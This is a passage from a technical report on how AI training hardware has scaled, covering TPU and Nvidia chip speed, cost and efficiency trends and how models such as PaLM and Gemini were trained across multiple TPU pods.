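TPU v2 had two matrix units of 128 by 128 multipliers, or 32,768 multipliers in all, so its peak of 46 TFLOP/s implies a clock rate of 0.7 GHz. TPU v5p had eight units of the same size and an implied clock rate of 1.75 GHz. The tenfold gain in peak speed came entirely from having four times as many multipliers and running them 2.5 times as fast.

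Some of these steps involved only modest engineering changes. According to Jouppi, TPU v3 could have few changes to its logic because most of the team was still getting v2 to work. The engineers tightened the chip's layout and fitted a second matrix unit into each of its two cores.

Ironwood was a bigger change. It has two pieces of silicon, called dies, in one package, and its matrix units measure 256 by 256 instead of 128 by 128. Each unit therefore has four times as many multipliers, and each number that enters passes through 256 of them instead of 128, so the unit does more arithmetic for each number it fetches.

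Ironwood's published number of BF16 units does not fit its published speed. Jouppi and colleagues list four, which would have to run at 4.4 GHz to reach 2,307 TFLOP/s, while the 8-bit units they list need only 2.2 GHz to reach 4,614 TFLOP/s. Eight BF16 units at 2.2 GHz would match the published speed, so the correct number is probably eight. If so, Ironwood has four times as many multipliers as v5p, with a factor of two coming from the second die, and its clock is about 1.26 times as fast.

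Shorter numbers provide the last factor of two. A floating-point number has a sign, an exponent that sets its size and a fraction that sets its precision. The standard 32-bit format has 8 exponent bits and 23 fraction bits. BF16 keeps the 8 exponent bits but only 7 fraction bits, whereas the older 16-bit format, FP16, has 5 and 10. Neural networks work fairly well with imprecise numbers, but they need a wide range of sizes, and FP16's range was too narrow for Google's training software.

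Short fractions save a lot of silicon because the size of a multiplier grows roughly with the square of the fraction's length. The TPU multiplies BF16 numbers but adds the results in 32 bits, so the sum of many small values stays accurate. Moving from 16 to 8 bits saves more silicon, as well as memory and bandwidth. Ironwood is the first of these chips to run faster with 8-bit numbers; v5p has the same speed in both formats.

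The hundredfold gain per chip is the product of gains of about 16 times from more multipliers, 3.1 times from faster clocks and 2 times from the shorter number format. Chip designers can't keep shortening the format for long, because going from 8 bits to 4 allows roughly one more doubling and leaves very few bits to remove.

### From one chip to a pod

Jouppi and colleagues report a 3,600-fold gain in the peak speed of a whole pod, which is 100 times per chip multiplied by 36 times as many chips. They describe this as growth of nearly 100% a year. But doubling every year for eight years gives only 256 times. The actual rate is:

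3,600^(1/8) ≈ 2.8 times a year

The 3,600-fold increase in speed from Google's TPU v2 to Ironwood works out to about 2.8 times a year. However, it compares Ironwood's speed in an 8-bit format (FP8) with v2's speed in a 16-bit format (BF16). Using BF16 for both gives an increase of about 1,800 times, or 2.6 times a year.

TPU pods grew from 256 chips in v2 to 8,960 in v5p. Ironwood pods have only 3% more chips than v5p pods, so nearly all of their gain in computing power came from faster chips.

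The 1,800-fold gain in pod speed came with a 123-fold rise in rated power, or 3.4 times as much power per chip. Performance per watt rose about 15-fold in BF16. Jouppi and colleagues report a 30-fold rise, again comparing FP8 with BF16.

Total memory per pod grew more than 400-fold in eight years, from 4 terabytes for TPU v2 to 1.77 petabytes for Ironwood, while memory per chip grew only 12-fold. The text of the paper gives these pod totals correctly, but its table lists them as 4 and 1,769 petabytes. The unit should be terabytes, since a TPU v2 pod has 256 chips with 16 gigabytes each, or about 4 terabytes.

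Memory is arguably more relevant than speed to the growth in parameter counts. Switch-C's 1.6 trillion parameters take up about 6.3 terabytes at four bytes each, which is more than the memory of a TPU v2 pod but less than the 33 terabytes of a v3 pod. Google trained Switch-C on 1,024 chips, the number in a v3 pod, about two years after that pod appeared.

### How fast Nvidia's chips improved

Google designs the TPU largely for its own use, and most other developers train on Nvidia's GPUs. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) fits exponential trends to the specifications of 102 of these GPUs, released between 2007 and 2025. Peak FP16 speed grew by 62% a year, doubling every 1.43 years. The speed of each year's fastest chip grew by 69% a year.

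Other measures grew much more slowly. Memory capacity and bandwidth each rose by about 23% a year, launch prices by 15% and rated power by 5%. For the fastest chips, prices rose by 23% a year and power by 9%.

Earlier surveys found slower growth in speed. Rahman (2024), in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, estimated that 16-bit speed grew 36% a year. Over the 18 years from 2007 to 2025, that rate gives a 250-fold gain, while the later survey's 62% gives about 6,100-fold.

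Most of the disagreement comes from how the researchers treat tensor cores, Nvidia's version of the matrix unit, first introduced in 2017. Epoch AI's surveys measured improvement within one kind of arithmetic and counted the move to tensor cores separately. According to Epoch AI's *Machine Learning Trends*, switching from ordinary 32-bit arithmetic to 16-bit tensor cores gave a further tenfold gain. Multiplying 250 by 10 gives 2,500, much closer to 6,100.

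Del Sozzo and colleagues combined speeds for different number formats and core types in a single trend. Nvidia's chips had no hardware for 16-bit arithmetic (FP16) before 2016, so the researchers used 32-bit speeds for the earlier years and tensor-core speeds once tensor cores existed. Their trend therefore includes two one-off changes, from 32 bits to 16 and from ordinary cores to tensor cores. That is the right choice for measuring how much faster AI arithmetic became, but it is less suitable for forecasting, because future chips will already have 16-bit hardware and tensor cores. The other surveys also covered many rarely used chips from several manufacturers, which Del Sozzo and colleagues consider another reason those surveys found lower rates.

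Nvidia's V100, the first chip with tensor cores, had a peak of 125 TFLOP/s in 2017, and the B200 of 2024 has 2,250. That is an 18-fold gain in seven years, or a factor of 1.5 per year, which is between the two surveys' rates.

Huang's law, named after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, gives a faster rate. Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU price performance* lists it as a doubling every 1.08 years, or 1.9 times a year. Del Sozzo and colleagues object that it compares 16-bit speeds for older chips with speeds in formats as short as 4 bits for newer ones. Faster 4-bit arithmetic does not help a developer who trains in 16 bits.

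Nvidia also achieved part of its gain by giving more of each chip to AI and less to the 64-bit arithmetic that scientific simulations often need. The 64-bit speed of its best chips has fallen since 2022. AMD's leading chip of 2025 is 63 times as fast as Nvidia's on 64-bit work, although the two are nearly equal in FP16.

### Speed per dollar and per watt

A chip that is twice as fast but costs twice as much doesn't make a training run cheaper. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that FP16 speed grew by 62% a year, while FP16 speed per dollar grew by 41%.

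Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar* divides the combined performance of the AI chips sold in each quarter from 2023 to 2025 by the total spent on them. It measures performance in bit-operations, meaning operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number. A chip that runs twice as fast in 8 bits as in 16 therefore has the same measured performance in both formats.

Performance per dollar, adjusted for inflation, grew by 49% a year on this measure, with a 90% interval from 36% to 66%. The growth was very uneven, at only 6% a year until mid-2024, after which performance per dollar roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Three years with only one big change of generation are a weak basis for a long-term trend, but a nine-year comparison in the same analysis also gives about 49% a year. Nvidia's GB300 costs 5.5 times as much as its P100 did in 2016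 and delivers 37 times the performance per dollar.

*To Store or To Regenerate?* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a fitted trend in which the price of FP16 speed fell by 30% a year, equivalent to 43% more speed per dollar each year (1 ÷ 0.7 ≈ 1.43). The price fell by 41% a year when each chip's speed was measured in the shortest number format its tensor cores support. The FP16 trend depends on the older chips in the series. Between the V100 in 2017 and the B200 in 2024, the price fell from about $92 to about $18 per TFLOP/s, or only 21% a year.

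Nvidia's prices include its profit, while Epoch AI's data lists Google's TPUs at roughly what Google pays its manufacturing partners. Google's TPU v6e appears to give more than twice the average performance per dollar, but an outside customer would probably pay more for it.

The trend in energy efficiency is similar. Google's 15-fold gain in BF16 speed per watt over eight years matches the annual rate in Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024). Zheng and colleagues found that the energy needed for 10¹² FP16 operations fell from 14.1 joules on the P100 in 2016 to 1.28 on the A100 in 2020 and 0.44 on the B200 in 2024. Efficiency improved 11-fold in the first four years and less than threefold in the next four. Chips gained tensor cores in the first period, and no later change has been as important for 16-bit arithmetic.

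Morand, Névéol and Ligozat (2025), in *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising*, estimated the energy used to train 234 models and found that it grew exponentially over the past decade despite more efficient chips. They put GPT-4's training at about 33 gigawatt-hours, including cooling and other overheads. If training compute grows by a factor of four each year and efficiency by a factor of 1.4, energy use still grows nearly threefold each year.

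### Why peak speed overstates useful speed

Morand and colleagues estimated utilization across many training runs by comparing the chip-hours that developers reported with the chip-hours the runs would have needed at peak speed. In their best fit, chips ran at about 27% of peak speed.

A chip can't calculate faster than its memory supplies the numbers, so the speed of a calculation has two limits:

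useful speed ≤ the smaller of peak speed and (memory bandwidth × operations per byte)

Operations per byte is the number of calculations a chip performs for each byte it reads from memory. TPU v2 needed at least 66 operations per byte to reach its peak speed (46 × 10¹² ÷ 700 × 10⁹). Ironwood needs 316 in BF16 and twice as many in FP8. The minimum rose because arithmetic speed improved much more than memory bandwidth.

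A calculation with 100 operations per byte could run at TPU v2's full 46 TFLOP/s, but Ironwood's memory would limit it to 730 TFLOP/s, less than a third of that chip's BF16 peak. Ironwood would therefore be about 16 times as fast as TPU v2 on this calculation, compared with 50 times at peak. This limit slows operations that read a lot of data and do little with it. Large matrix multiplications, which make up most of the work in training a language model, reuse each number often enough to avoid it.

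Published peak speeds can also be based on generous assumptions. Nvidia calculates its figures at a boost clock rate, which a chip may not sustain for weeks. For many of its chips, it also publishes a second figure, twice as high, for "sparse" arithmetic, which requires at least two of every four neighbouring numbers to be zero. Ordinary training doesn't produce that pattern. Using the sparse figures would add about 10 percentage points to the growth rate that Del Sozzo and colleagues found.

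Growth in peak speed can still accurately reflect growth in useful speed. If chips achieve 27% of their peak at both the start and end of a period, the two grow at the same rate. The error is larger when peak speed is used to estimate how long a training run will take, because at 27% of peak the run takes almost four times as long as estimated.

### The gains side by side

The table below shows how much the main quantities grew over two periods. The first, 2012 to 2021, is the one used in the informal comparison between the cat network and the first trillion-parameter models. The second, 2017 to 2025, matches the TPU data. Except for pods, the gains come from applying a fitted yearly rate to each period, so that the result doesn't depend on any single model or chip.

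| Quantity | Yearly rate | Gain, 2012–2021 | Gain, 2017–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moore's law | 1.41 times | 23 | 16 |
| Speed per dollar (Nvidia, FP16) | 1.41 times | 22 | 15 |
| Speed per chip (Nvidia, FP16) | 1.62 times | 78 | 48 |
| Stored parameters | 2 times | about 500 | about 260 |
| Speed per pod or cluster (BF16 for TPUs) | none fitted | 3,500 | 1,800 |
| Training compute of notable models | 4.1 times | 330,000 | 80,000 |

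The 3,500-fold gain for a cluster compares the 16,000 CPU cores Google used in 2012 with a TPU v4 pod. It is based on an assumed 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s per core, the figure also used to estimate the cat network's compute.

The speeds of individual chips agree well with the fitted rate. *AI Compute Architecture and Evolution Trends* (2025) lists 3.5 TFLOP/s for Nvidia's K20X, a data-centre GPU from 2012. A TPU v4 is 78 times as fast as the K20X, though this compares the TPU's 16-bit speed with the K20X's 32-bit speed. The rate for parameters is the least certain in the table, because the largest published models have hardly grown since 2021.

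Chips for AI improved considerably faster than Moore's law, at least in the arithmetic that AI uses. Accelerators became about 78 times faster. The number of parameters grew 1,600-fold from the cat network to Switch-C, which far exceeds Moore's law but exceeds the gain in accelerator speed by much less.

Against the hardware that Google actually used in 2012, the gap almost disappears. Each machine in that cluster had 16 cores, which on the same assumption gives:

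16 cores × 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s = 0.32 TFLOP/s

A single TPU v3 chip, from 2018, is 380 times as fast as the assumed CPU server, and a TPU v4, from 2021, is 860 times as fast. Replacing a CPU server with one chip therefore gave a gain approaching 1,000 times, about half as large as Switch-C's growth in parameters. If the server had used the newest cores of 2012, which could do twice as many operations per cycle, the gain for a TPU v4 would be 430 times.

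The right baseline depends on the purpose of the comparison. The CPU server is a fair starting point for explaining how Google got from the cat network to Switch-C, because Google switched from CPUs to accelerators in between. But a company can make that switch only once. AlexNet's developers had already made it by 2012, so for them the later improvement in chips was closer to 80 times than 860. The lower figure is also a better guide to future gains, though even it includes the introduction of tensor cores and 16-bit arithmetic.

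Training compute grew faster than chip speed on every baseline. From 2012 to 2021, it rose 330,000-fold, which is about 4,200 times the gain in speed per chip and almost 400 times the gain from a CPU server to a TPU v4. From 2017 to 2025, it rose 80,000-fold, about 44 times the 1,800-fold gain in the BF16 speed of a TPU pod. A developer who kept up with the trend using TPUs had to make up that difference by training for longer, getting more useful work out of each chip, or using several pods at once.

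## Engineering reports: training one model across several TPU pods

Using several pods for one training run helps only if they don't spend most of their time waiting for each other. Chips within a pod exchange data over a fast dedicated network, but separate pods are usually connected only by the slower data-centre network. Google's engineers have described several ways around this in reports on finished models, demonstrations and, most recently, hardware that Google wants to sell.

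### Dividing a model among chips

A large model doesn't fit in one chip's memory. In *Google Cloud demonstrates the world's largest distributed training job*, Anantharaman (2023) counts three four-byte numbers for every parameter during training. For PaLM's 540 billion parameters, that comes to 6.5 terabytes, the combined memory of about 190 TPU v4 chips. Time is an even bigger problem, since a single TPU v4 running at peak speed would take nearly 290 years to train PaLM.

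Engineers divide the work in three main ways and usually combine them. In data parallelism, each group of chips holds a full copy of the model and processes its own share of the batch, the set of examples used for one update. Each group computes a gradient, a list of numbers that indicate how to adjust each parameter. The groups average their gradients before updating, so all the copies stay identical. They need to exchange data only once per step, and the amount depends on the number of parameters, not the size of the batch.

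Tensor parallelism splits each layer's matrices across chips. Each chip multiplies its own part, and the chips must combine their partial results before the next layer can start. Because they communicate in every layer, in both the forward and backward passes, they need the fastest links available.

Pipeline parallelism gives different layers to different chips. A chip passes on only the output of its last layer, which takes little bandwidth, but later stages have nothing to do at the start of a batch and earlier ones have nothing to do at the end. If engineers cut the batch into M pieces and the model into S stages, the forward pass takes M + S − 1 time slots, and each stage works in only M of them:

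idle share = (S − 1) ÷ (M + S − 1)

Each stage is idle for the same share of the backward pass. With 16 stages and 64 pieces, that share is 15 ÷ 79, or 19%. A pipeline can still be faster than splitting the layers. Barham, Chowdhery and colleagues (2022), in *Pathways*, trained a model with 3 billion parameters on 128 TPU cores both ways. The pipeline with 16 stages processed 131,400 tokens a second, compared with 125,700 when they split the layers, because the extra communication from splitting took more time than the pipeline lost to idling.

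### The network inside a pod

A pod's chips are connected in a torus, a grid whose opposite edges join so that every row forms a ring. TPU v2 and v3 used a two-dimensional grid that linked each chip to four neighbours. TPU v4 and later TPUs built for training use a three-dimensional grid with six links per chip.

Rings are good for averaging gradients. Each chip in a ring of n chips cuts its gradient into n pieces. The pieces travel round the ring, and each chip adds its own values as they pass, until every chip holds one piece summed across all the chips. A second trip round the ring gives every chip all the summed pieces. In total, each chip sends about twice the size of the gradient, and that amount hardly changes as the ring gets longer.

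In a fixed grid, one broken machine leaves a hole. Jouppi and colleagues explain how Google dealt with this from TPU v4 onwards. Each rack holds a cube of 4 by 4 by 4 chips connected by electrical cables. Each of the cube's six faces has 16 optical links, which run to 48 switches that use tiny mirrors to redirect the light. The switches can join any cube to any other, so 64 cubes anywhere on the floor can form a pod of 4,096 chips. When a cube fails, the switches leave it out and connect a spare. The mirrors move in milliseconds, but rearranging the whole torus takes ten seconds, according to Glenn K. Lockwood's notes on TPU v4.

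A pod of Ironwood, the 2025 chip, has 2,304 CPU servers, each controlling four chips. If each server works 99.9% of the time and failures are independent, all of them work at once only about 10% of the time (0.999^2304 ≈ 0.10), which is why spares matter. Four jobs of 2,048 chips each need only 128 of the pod's 144 cubes, leaving 16 in reserve.

The switches also made pods easier to build and share. Google could not use a TPU v3 pod until technicians had installed all 1,024 chips and every cable, and a 128-chip job had to wait until 128 adjacent chips were idle. From v4 on, Google could use each rack as soon as it was ready.

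### Four pods in one grid

The first large attempt to go beyond a single pod connected pods directly instead of through the data-centre network. *Exploring the limits of Concurrency in ML Training on Google TPUs* (Kumar, Wang and colleagues, 2020) describes a "multipod" of 4,096 TPU v3 chips. Optical cables joined the edges of neighbouring pods, so four pods formed a single grid of 128 by 32 chips.

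The cables between pods were longer and slower than the links inside each pod, so the engineers first summed the gradients along the columns of 32 chips, each of which lay within one pod. Each chip then held 1/32 of its column's summed gradients and had to send only that part along the rows, which crossed the slower cables.

Google entered the machine in MLPerf, an industry contest to train specified models to a required accuracy as fast as possible. The machine trained four of them in 16 to 28 seconds each, though preparing the fastest run took almost five minutes. The contest showed that 4,096 chips could work together, but the models were small and none was a frontier model.

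In the contest, communication took 22% of each step for ResNet-50, an image classifier, and 27% for BERT, a language model. Adding chips leaves each one with less arithmetic, but exchanging gradients takes about as long as before, so communication takes up more of each step and limits the speedup.

Soon afterwards, DeepMind trained Gopher to completion across several TPU v3 pods. It used up to 4,096 chips, with data and tensor parallelism inside each pod and pipeline parallelism between pods.

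### How PaLM used two pods

Google trained PaLM without pipeline parallelism. *Pathways Language Model (PaLM)* (Narang and Chowdhery, 2022) reports that the training used 6,144 TPU v4 chips, the largest TPU configuration for training at that time. Half the chips were in one pod and half in another, and the data-centre network connected the two pods.

Google first needed new software, because its JAX programs could exchange data between chips only over a pod's own network and so could not span two pods. Barham and colleagues built Pathways, which let a single program use both networks.

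That design could cause deadlock. A TPU can't interrupt a calculation once it has started, so if one chip starts job A while its partner starts job B, each can wait for the other forever. Pathways therefore uses a scheduler for each group of connected chips to make them all start their jobs in the same order. The control program is also further from the chips than in JAX, so its instructions take longer to arrive. Pathways hides most of this delay by preparing later calculations while earlier ones run, which is possible because the size of each result is usually known in advance. On 2,048 TPUs, calculations of at least 35 milliseconds hid the delay completely.

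Analytics India Magazine's *The interesting strategy behind training Google's PaLM* sets out what happened in each training step:

1. The control program sent half of the batch to each pod.
2. Each pod ran the forward and backward passes on its half, using data and tensor parallelism among its own 3,072 chips, and so obtained a gradient.
3. Each pod sent its gradient to the other over the data-centre network.
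4. Each pod added the two gradients together and updated its own copy of the model.

Both pods started with the same parameters and applied the same update, so their copies remained identical to the last bit.

### Why the slower network was enough

Barham and colleagues tested this arrangement on a language model with 136 billion parameters. They divided it between two groups of 1,024 TPU cores, connected only through the data-centre network. Combining the gradients moved 1,030 gigabytes between the groups, or nearly four bytes per parameter in each direction. The two groups achieved about 97% of the speed of a single group of 2,048 cores. By this measure, adding a second group makes training about 1.94 times as fast.

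A rough calculation for PaLM explains why so little time is lost. At four bytes per parameter, each pod had to send 2,160 gigabytes per step. But a pod's chips were attached to 768 servers, which could all send at once, so each server sent only 2.8 gigabytes. Assume a connection of 100 gigabits a second, the figure Google gave for each machine in a 2023 cluster:

2.8 gigabytes ÷ 12.5 gigabytes per second ≈ 0.2 seconds

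Now suppose that each step covered 4 million tokens and that the chips did useful work at 43% of their peak speed of 275 × 10¹² FLOP/s:

6 × 540 × 10⁹ × 4 × 10⁶ FLOP ÷ (6,144 × 275 × 10¹² × 0.43 FLOP/s) ≈ 18 seconds

On these assumptions, the exchange adds only about 1% to the step time. A real network would be somewhat slower because all the servers send at the same moment, but the exchange could take much longer without slowing training significantly.

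Splitting each layer between the pods would have been far more demanding. A standard transformer with L layers, each W numbers wide, has about 12LW² parameters, so that is how many numbers a gradient contains. Tensor parallelism needs about four exchanges per layer, and each carries W numbers for every one of the T tokens in the batch. The ratio of the two is:

4LTW ÷ 12LW² = T ÷ 3W

With a batch of 4 million tokens and a model width of 20,000, plausible values for a model of PaLM's size, tensor parallelism moves about 67 times as much data as data parallelism. The next layer would also have to wait for each exchange to finish. Google therefore kept tensor-parallel traffic inside the pods, where the links were fast.

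### How efficiently PaLM used its chips

Narang and Chowdhery report that PaLM reached 57.8% "hardware FLOPs utilization", the highest yet for a language model at that scale. This figure includes repeated arithmetic, because chips often save memory by discarding intermediate results from the forward pass and recalculating them during the backward pass. The ordinary measure, which Google's *TPU v4 benchmarking* calls model FLOPs utilization, excludes the repeated work. If the chips repeated the whole forward pass, they did eight operations per parameter and token instead of six, and model FLOPs utilization was 57.8% × 6 ÷ 8, or 43%.

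The average over the whole run was probably lower still. Jouppi and Swing (2023) give a training time of 56 days, and PaLM's training compute was 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP:

2.5 × 10²⁴ ÷ (6,144 chips × 56 days × 86,400 seconds × 275 × 10¹² FLOP/s) ≈ 31%

Failures and restarts account for part of the difference between 43% and 31%. Google may also have run smaller batches or fewer chips some of the time. A utilization figure usually describes a run when everything is working.

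### 50,000 chips without a finished model

In November 2023 Google Cloud ran a single training job on 50,944 chips in 199 pods, and believed it was the largest such job anyone had publicly disclosed. The job used TPU v5e, a cheaper chip that comes in pods of only 256. Two and a half pods of the larger TPU v5p would have the same peak speed, so the number of pods makes the job sound bigger than it was.

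The software, called Multislice, extended PaLM's method from two copies of the model to one copy per pod. Within each pod, each chip stored a share of the parameters and fetched the others as needed. The network inside the pods could carry 73,400 terabits a second in total, about 58 times the 1,270 terabits a second between pods.

Storage was much slower than either, at one terabit a second. A model with 128 billion parameters takes 1.5 terabytes during training, and by default each of the 199 pods would have read its own copy from storage after a restart. Anantharaman calculates that this would take about 40 minutes. The engineers had one pod read the file and pass it to the others, which in principle takes 16 seconds. Reading training data also became a bottleneck at 64 pods, until the engineers assigned that task to only some of the machines.

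The full cluster achieved 5.32 × 10¹⁸ operations a second with 8-bit numbers. This is 53% of the chips' 16-bit peak, the comparison Google prefers, but only about 27% of their 8-bit peak. The job was a scaling study on models with 16 to 128 billion parameters, and Google did not train any of them to completion on the full cluster. Start-up time rose almost in proportion to the number of chips, which matters more for a full training run that has to restart many times.

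### Gemini and the cost of interruptions

In long runs, the share of time lost to failures can matter as much as training speed between failures. Engineers track this lost time with goodput, the share of a run's time that produces useful training progress. A system that spends 10% of its time recovering from errors has a goodput of 90%.

Training software normally saves the model to storage at intervals and reloads the last saved copy after a failure. With data parallelism, though, other groups of chips already hold identical parameters. HackerNoon's *Gemini a family of highly capable multimodal models training infrastructure*, which reprints part of Google's report on Gemini 1.0, describes how the affected chips copied the model from an intact group instead of reading it from storage. Together with other copies kept in memory, this helped raise the goodput of Google's largest job from 85%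 to 97%.

Google trained Gemini 2.5 at a larger scale than PaLM and over greater distances. According to Jouppi and colleagues, it used multiple TPU v5p pods of 8,960 chips each, spread over several data centres. All the pods exchanged gradients at every step, and goodput was 93%. At that rate, a 100-day run would lose seven days, compared with three at 97%, which is a small loss given the extra chips. Google hasn't said how many pods it used, but two full pods would have had almost five times the peak speed of the chips that trained PaLM.

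Gemini 2.5 is the best evidence that one model can be trained across TPU pods at different sites, because it was a finished frontier model and the pods stayed synchronized throughout training.

### What stops engineers from adding more pods

Training more copies of the model in parallel requires more examples per step, and very large batches use examples less efficiently. Kumar and colleagues found that ResNet-50 reached the required accuracy after 44 passes through its data with batches of 4,096 images, but needed 88 passes with batches of 65,536. A batch 16 times as large therefore reduced the number of updates only eightfold and doubled the total arithmetic. One translation model couldn't use a larger batch, so the engineers split each layer across four cores instead, which made it 2.3 times as fast as on one core.

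Synchronized training also moves at the pace of the slowest machine, and Google Cloud notes that a single faulty component can disrupt the whole job. The more chips there are, the more often this happens. Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, use a simple formula:

average time between failures in the cluster = average time between failures per chip ÷ number of chips

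If each chip fails once a year, a pod of 8,960 chips has a failure about once an hour, a cluster of 150,000 about every three and a half minutes, and one of 1.2 million about every 26 seconds. Gemini 2.5's software could continue training with fewer chips after a failure, but training had to pause while the software detected the problem and rearranged the job.

Some faults don't stop the run. A slightly defective chip may occasionally produce a wrong number without any error message, which engineers call silent data corruption. In synchronized training, the wrong number reaches every copy of the model through the shared gradient. Google expected such events to affect Gemini 1.0 every week or two. With ten times as many chips of the same quality, they would happen about once a day.

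Ironwood includes hardware to catch these faults. It runs test patterns on its matrix units and repeats a random sample of other calculations on different circuits during idle moments. If the results differ, Google removes the chip. Jouppi and colleagues report that the second check has found defective chips that every other test missed.

### Letting the pods drift apart

All these problems become easier if the pods don't have to agree after every step. Douillard and others proposed a method called DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low-Communication training, that relaxes this requirement. Each cluster trains its own copy of the model on its own data for H steps, and only then do the clusters compare results. If θ is the model's parameters at the last comparison and θₘ is what cluster m has reached since, the average change across M clusters is:

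Δ = (1 ÷ M) × Σₘ (θ − θₘ)

Suppose a parameter starts at 1.00 and two clusters move it to 0.90 and 0.94. The average change, Δ, is 0.08, so averaging the copies gives 0.92. DiLoCo instead treats Δ as a gradient and adds momentum, which carries over part of the movement from earlier rounds. This produced much better models than averaging did.

*Distributed Low-Communication Training with Decoupled Momentum Optimization* (2025) measured the savings in data traffic on a small language model. With two machines, ordinary data parallelism transferred about 200,000 gigabytes and reached a perplexity of 34.1 (lower perplexity means the model predicts text better). Synchronizing the machines every 128 steps cut the traffic to 94 gigabytes and raised perplexity to 35.4. Synchronizing every 512 steps cut it to 24 gigabytes, with a perplexity of 36.4. A new variant transferred 6.7 gigabytes and reached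 a perplexity of 35.5.

These results are encouraging but noisy. With four machines, comparing every 128 steps gave a better model than comparing after every step (33.3 against 34.1). The 2,000-fold cut in traffic also looks too large, since exchanging data 128 times less often should cut traffic only about 128-fold. The ordinary method must have sent much more data in each exchange.

The original DiLoCo reduces total traffic but still sends the whole model at once. The later Streaming DiLoCo sends one fragment at a time while training continues, which avoids sudden bursts of network traffic. However, the clusters still have to proceed in step, so a failure in one can hold up all the others.

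Decoupled DiLoCo removes that requirement. Each cluster, or "learner", trains at its own speed and sends fragments to a central program on ordinary CPUs. The central program can combine them as soon as one learner has reported, although it waits briefly for others if there is time. It gives each learner a weight of

tokens processed × (tokens processed ÷ steps taken)

so a learner that has done more work since its last update counts for more. A learner that fails simply drops out and copies the current model when it returns.

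Douillard and colleagues simulated failures at a rate of one per chip per year. The table shows goodput for a single synchronized group that can keep running with fewer chips, and for the same chips divided into 8 or 16 learners.

| Simulated chips | One group | 8 learners | 16 learners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150,000 | 88% | 98% | 99% |
| 600,000 | 69% | 94% | 96% |
| 1.2 million | 58% | 88% | 93% |
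| 2.4 million | 40% | 80% | 86% |

Eight learners of 150,000 chips each, or 1.2 million chips in total, have the same goodput as a single group of 150,000 chips because each learner fails independently.

The models were about as good as those from ordinary training. A dense model with 5 billion parameters averaged 69.8 on text tests under simulated failures with 1.2 million chips, compared with 70.1 for ordinary training without failures. On image tests, the scores were 58.6 and 58.7. The method needed about a hundredth of the bandwidth.

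In a test that mixed two types of TPU, combining updates as soon as any learner sent one lowered the average image score from 37.6 to 25.7. Waiting briefly for slower learners raised it to 37.0 and kept every chip busy.

The experiments were far smaller than the simulations, running on the order of a thousand real chips, and the largest dense model had 9 billion parameters, a sixtieth of PaLM's size. Researchers are still working on how DiLoCo combines its copies of the model. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) considers borrowing techniques for merging separately trained models. For now, finished models provide much stronger evidence for Gemini 2.5's synchronized method than for DiLoCo.

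### The million-chip claim

Google announced its newest training chip, TPU 8t, in April 2026. A pod has 9,600 chips, only 4% more than an Ironwood pod. In *Our eighth generation TPUs*, Vahdat claims nearly three times the computing performance per pod, but that figure compares 4-bit arithmetic on the new chip with 8-bit on the old one. Since the shorter format doubles the speed of the matrix units, a pod's 8-bit performance is probably closer to 1.4 times that of an Ironwood pod.

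The bigger change is in the network between pods. Earlier TPUs shared Google's general data-centre network, while TPU 8t has a dedicated one called Virgo, as ServeTheHome reported from the Hot Chips conference. Gupta and Mugazambi (2026) say in *Inside the eighth-generation TPU* that Virgo offers up to four times the bandwidth of the previous generation. It can connect 134,000 chips, or about 14 pods. They also say that Google's software can train one model on more than a million chips. According to Google Cloud, the 134,000 chips would be in a single data centre and the million spread across several sites, which could also draw on several power supplies.

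Google has published no training run to support these claims about what the system can do. Vahdat's goodput figure of over 97% is a design target. In August 2026, Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units* still listed the chip as "Coming soon".

### How much the extra pods contributed

The table separates finished models from tests and plans.

| System | Chips | Pods | Reported efficiency | Status |
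|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multipod (2020) | 4,096 TPU v3 | 4 | 73–78% of step time spent computing | Benchmark contest |
| PaLM (2022) | 6,144 TPU v4 | 2 | 57.8% hardware utilization | Finished model |
| Multislice (2023) | 50,944 TPU v5e | 199 | 27% of 8-bit peak | Scaling study |
| Gemini 1.0 (2023) | TPU v4, number undisclosed | undisclosed | 97% goodput | Finished model |
| Gemini 2.5 (2025) | TPU v5p, number undisclosed | 2 or more | 93% goodput | Finished model |
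| TPU 8t (2026) | over 1 million | over 100 | 97% goodput targeted | Vendor claim |

Multi-pod training lets a developer use more chips on one model, but doesn't make each chip faster. A full TPU v4 pod has 4,096 chips, and Google trained PaLM on two pods with 1.5 times that many in total. That increase accounts for a very small part of the growth in training compute since the cat network.

Other developers reached a similar scale without pods, so large pods are evidently convenient but not necessary. Nvidia and Microsoft trained the 530-billion-parameter Megatron-Turing NLG on 2,240 A100 GPUs by combining data, tensor and pipeline parallelism. The 25,000 A100s that OpenAI reportedly used for GPT-4 had a combined peak speed of 7.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, more than four times that of PaLM's chips and about the same as two TPU v5p pods. Tom's Hardware's *Google splits its TPU into two chips for the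 first time* argues that single Nvidia GPUs are faster than TPUs, while Google's advantage is the size of its pods. Nvidia's current systems have at most 576 GPUs, so GPU jobs have to use a slower network at a much smaller scale than TPU jobs do.

Longer training seems to have mattered more than extra pods. Training compute outgrew TPU pod speed by a factor of 44 from 2017 to 2025. At the rate Epoch AI measured from 2018, training time would grow about 30-fold in eight years, leaving a factor of about 1.5, which a second pod would cover. This estimate is rough because the two trends describe different sets of models, but it fits what Google has disclosed.

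Extra pods will matter much more if training runs stop getting longer. The number of chips per pod has almost stopped growing, so if training compute keeps growing 4.1 times a year and TPU chips keep getting 1.63 times faster each year, the number of pods in each run would have to grow about 2.5 times a year. That is a factor of 100 over five years, so a developer who uses two pods today would need about 200, or nearly two million chips.

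## Supply projections: chips, power, time and data

Training a model on two million chips requires factories that can make the chips and power companies that can supply the electricity. Supply projections estimate when such inputs will run short. Forecasters start with a future training run, work out what it would need, and estimate how much of each input one developer could get by that date. They then convert each supply into FLOP to find the largest run it would allow. The smallest of these figures is the limit, because a run needs every input at once.

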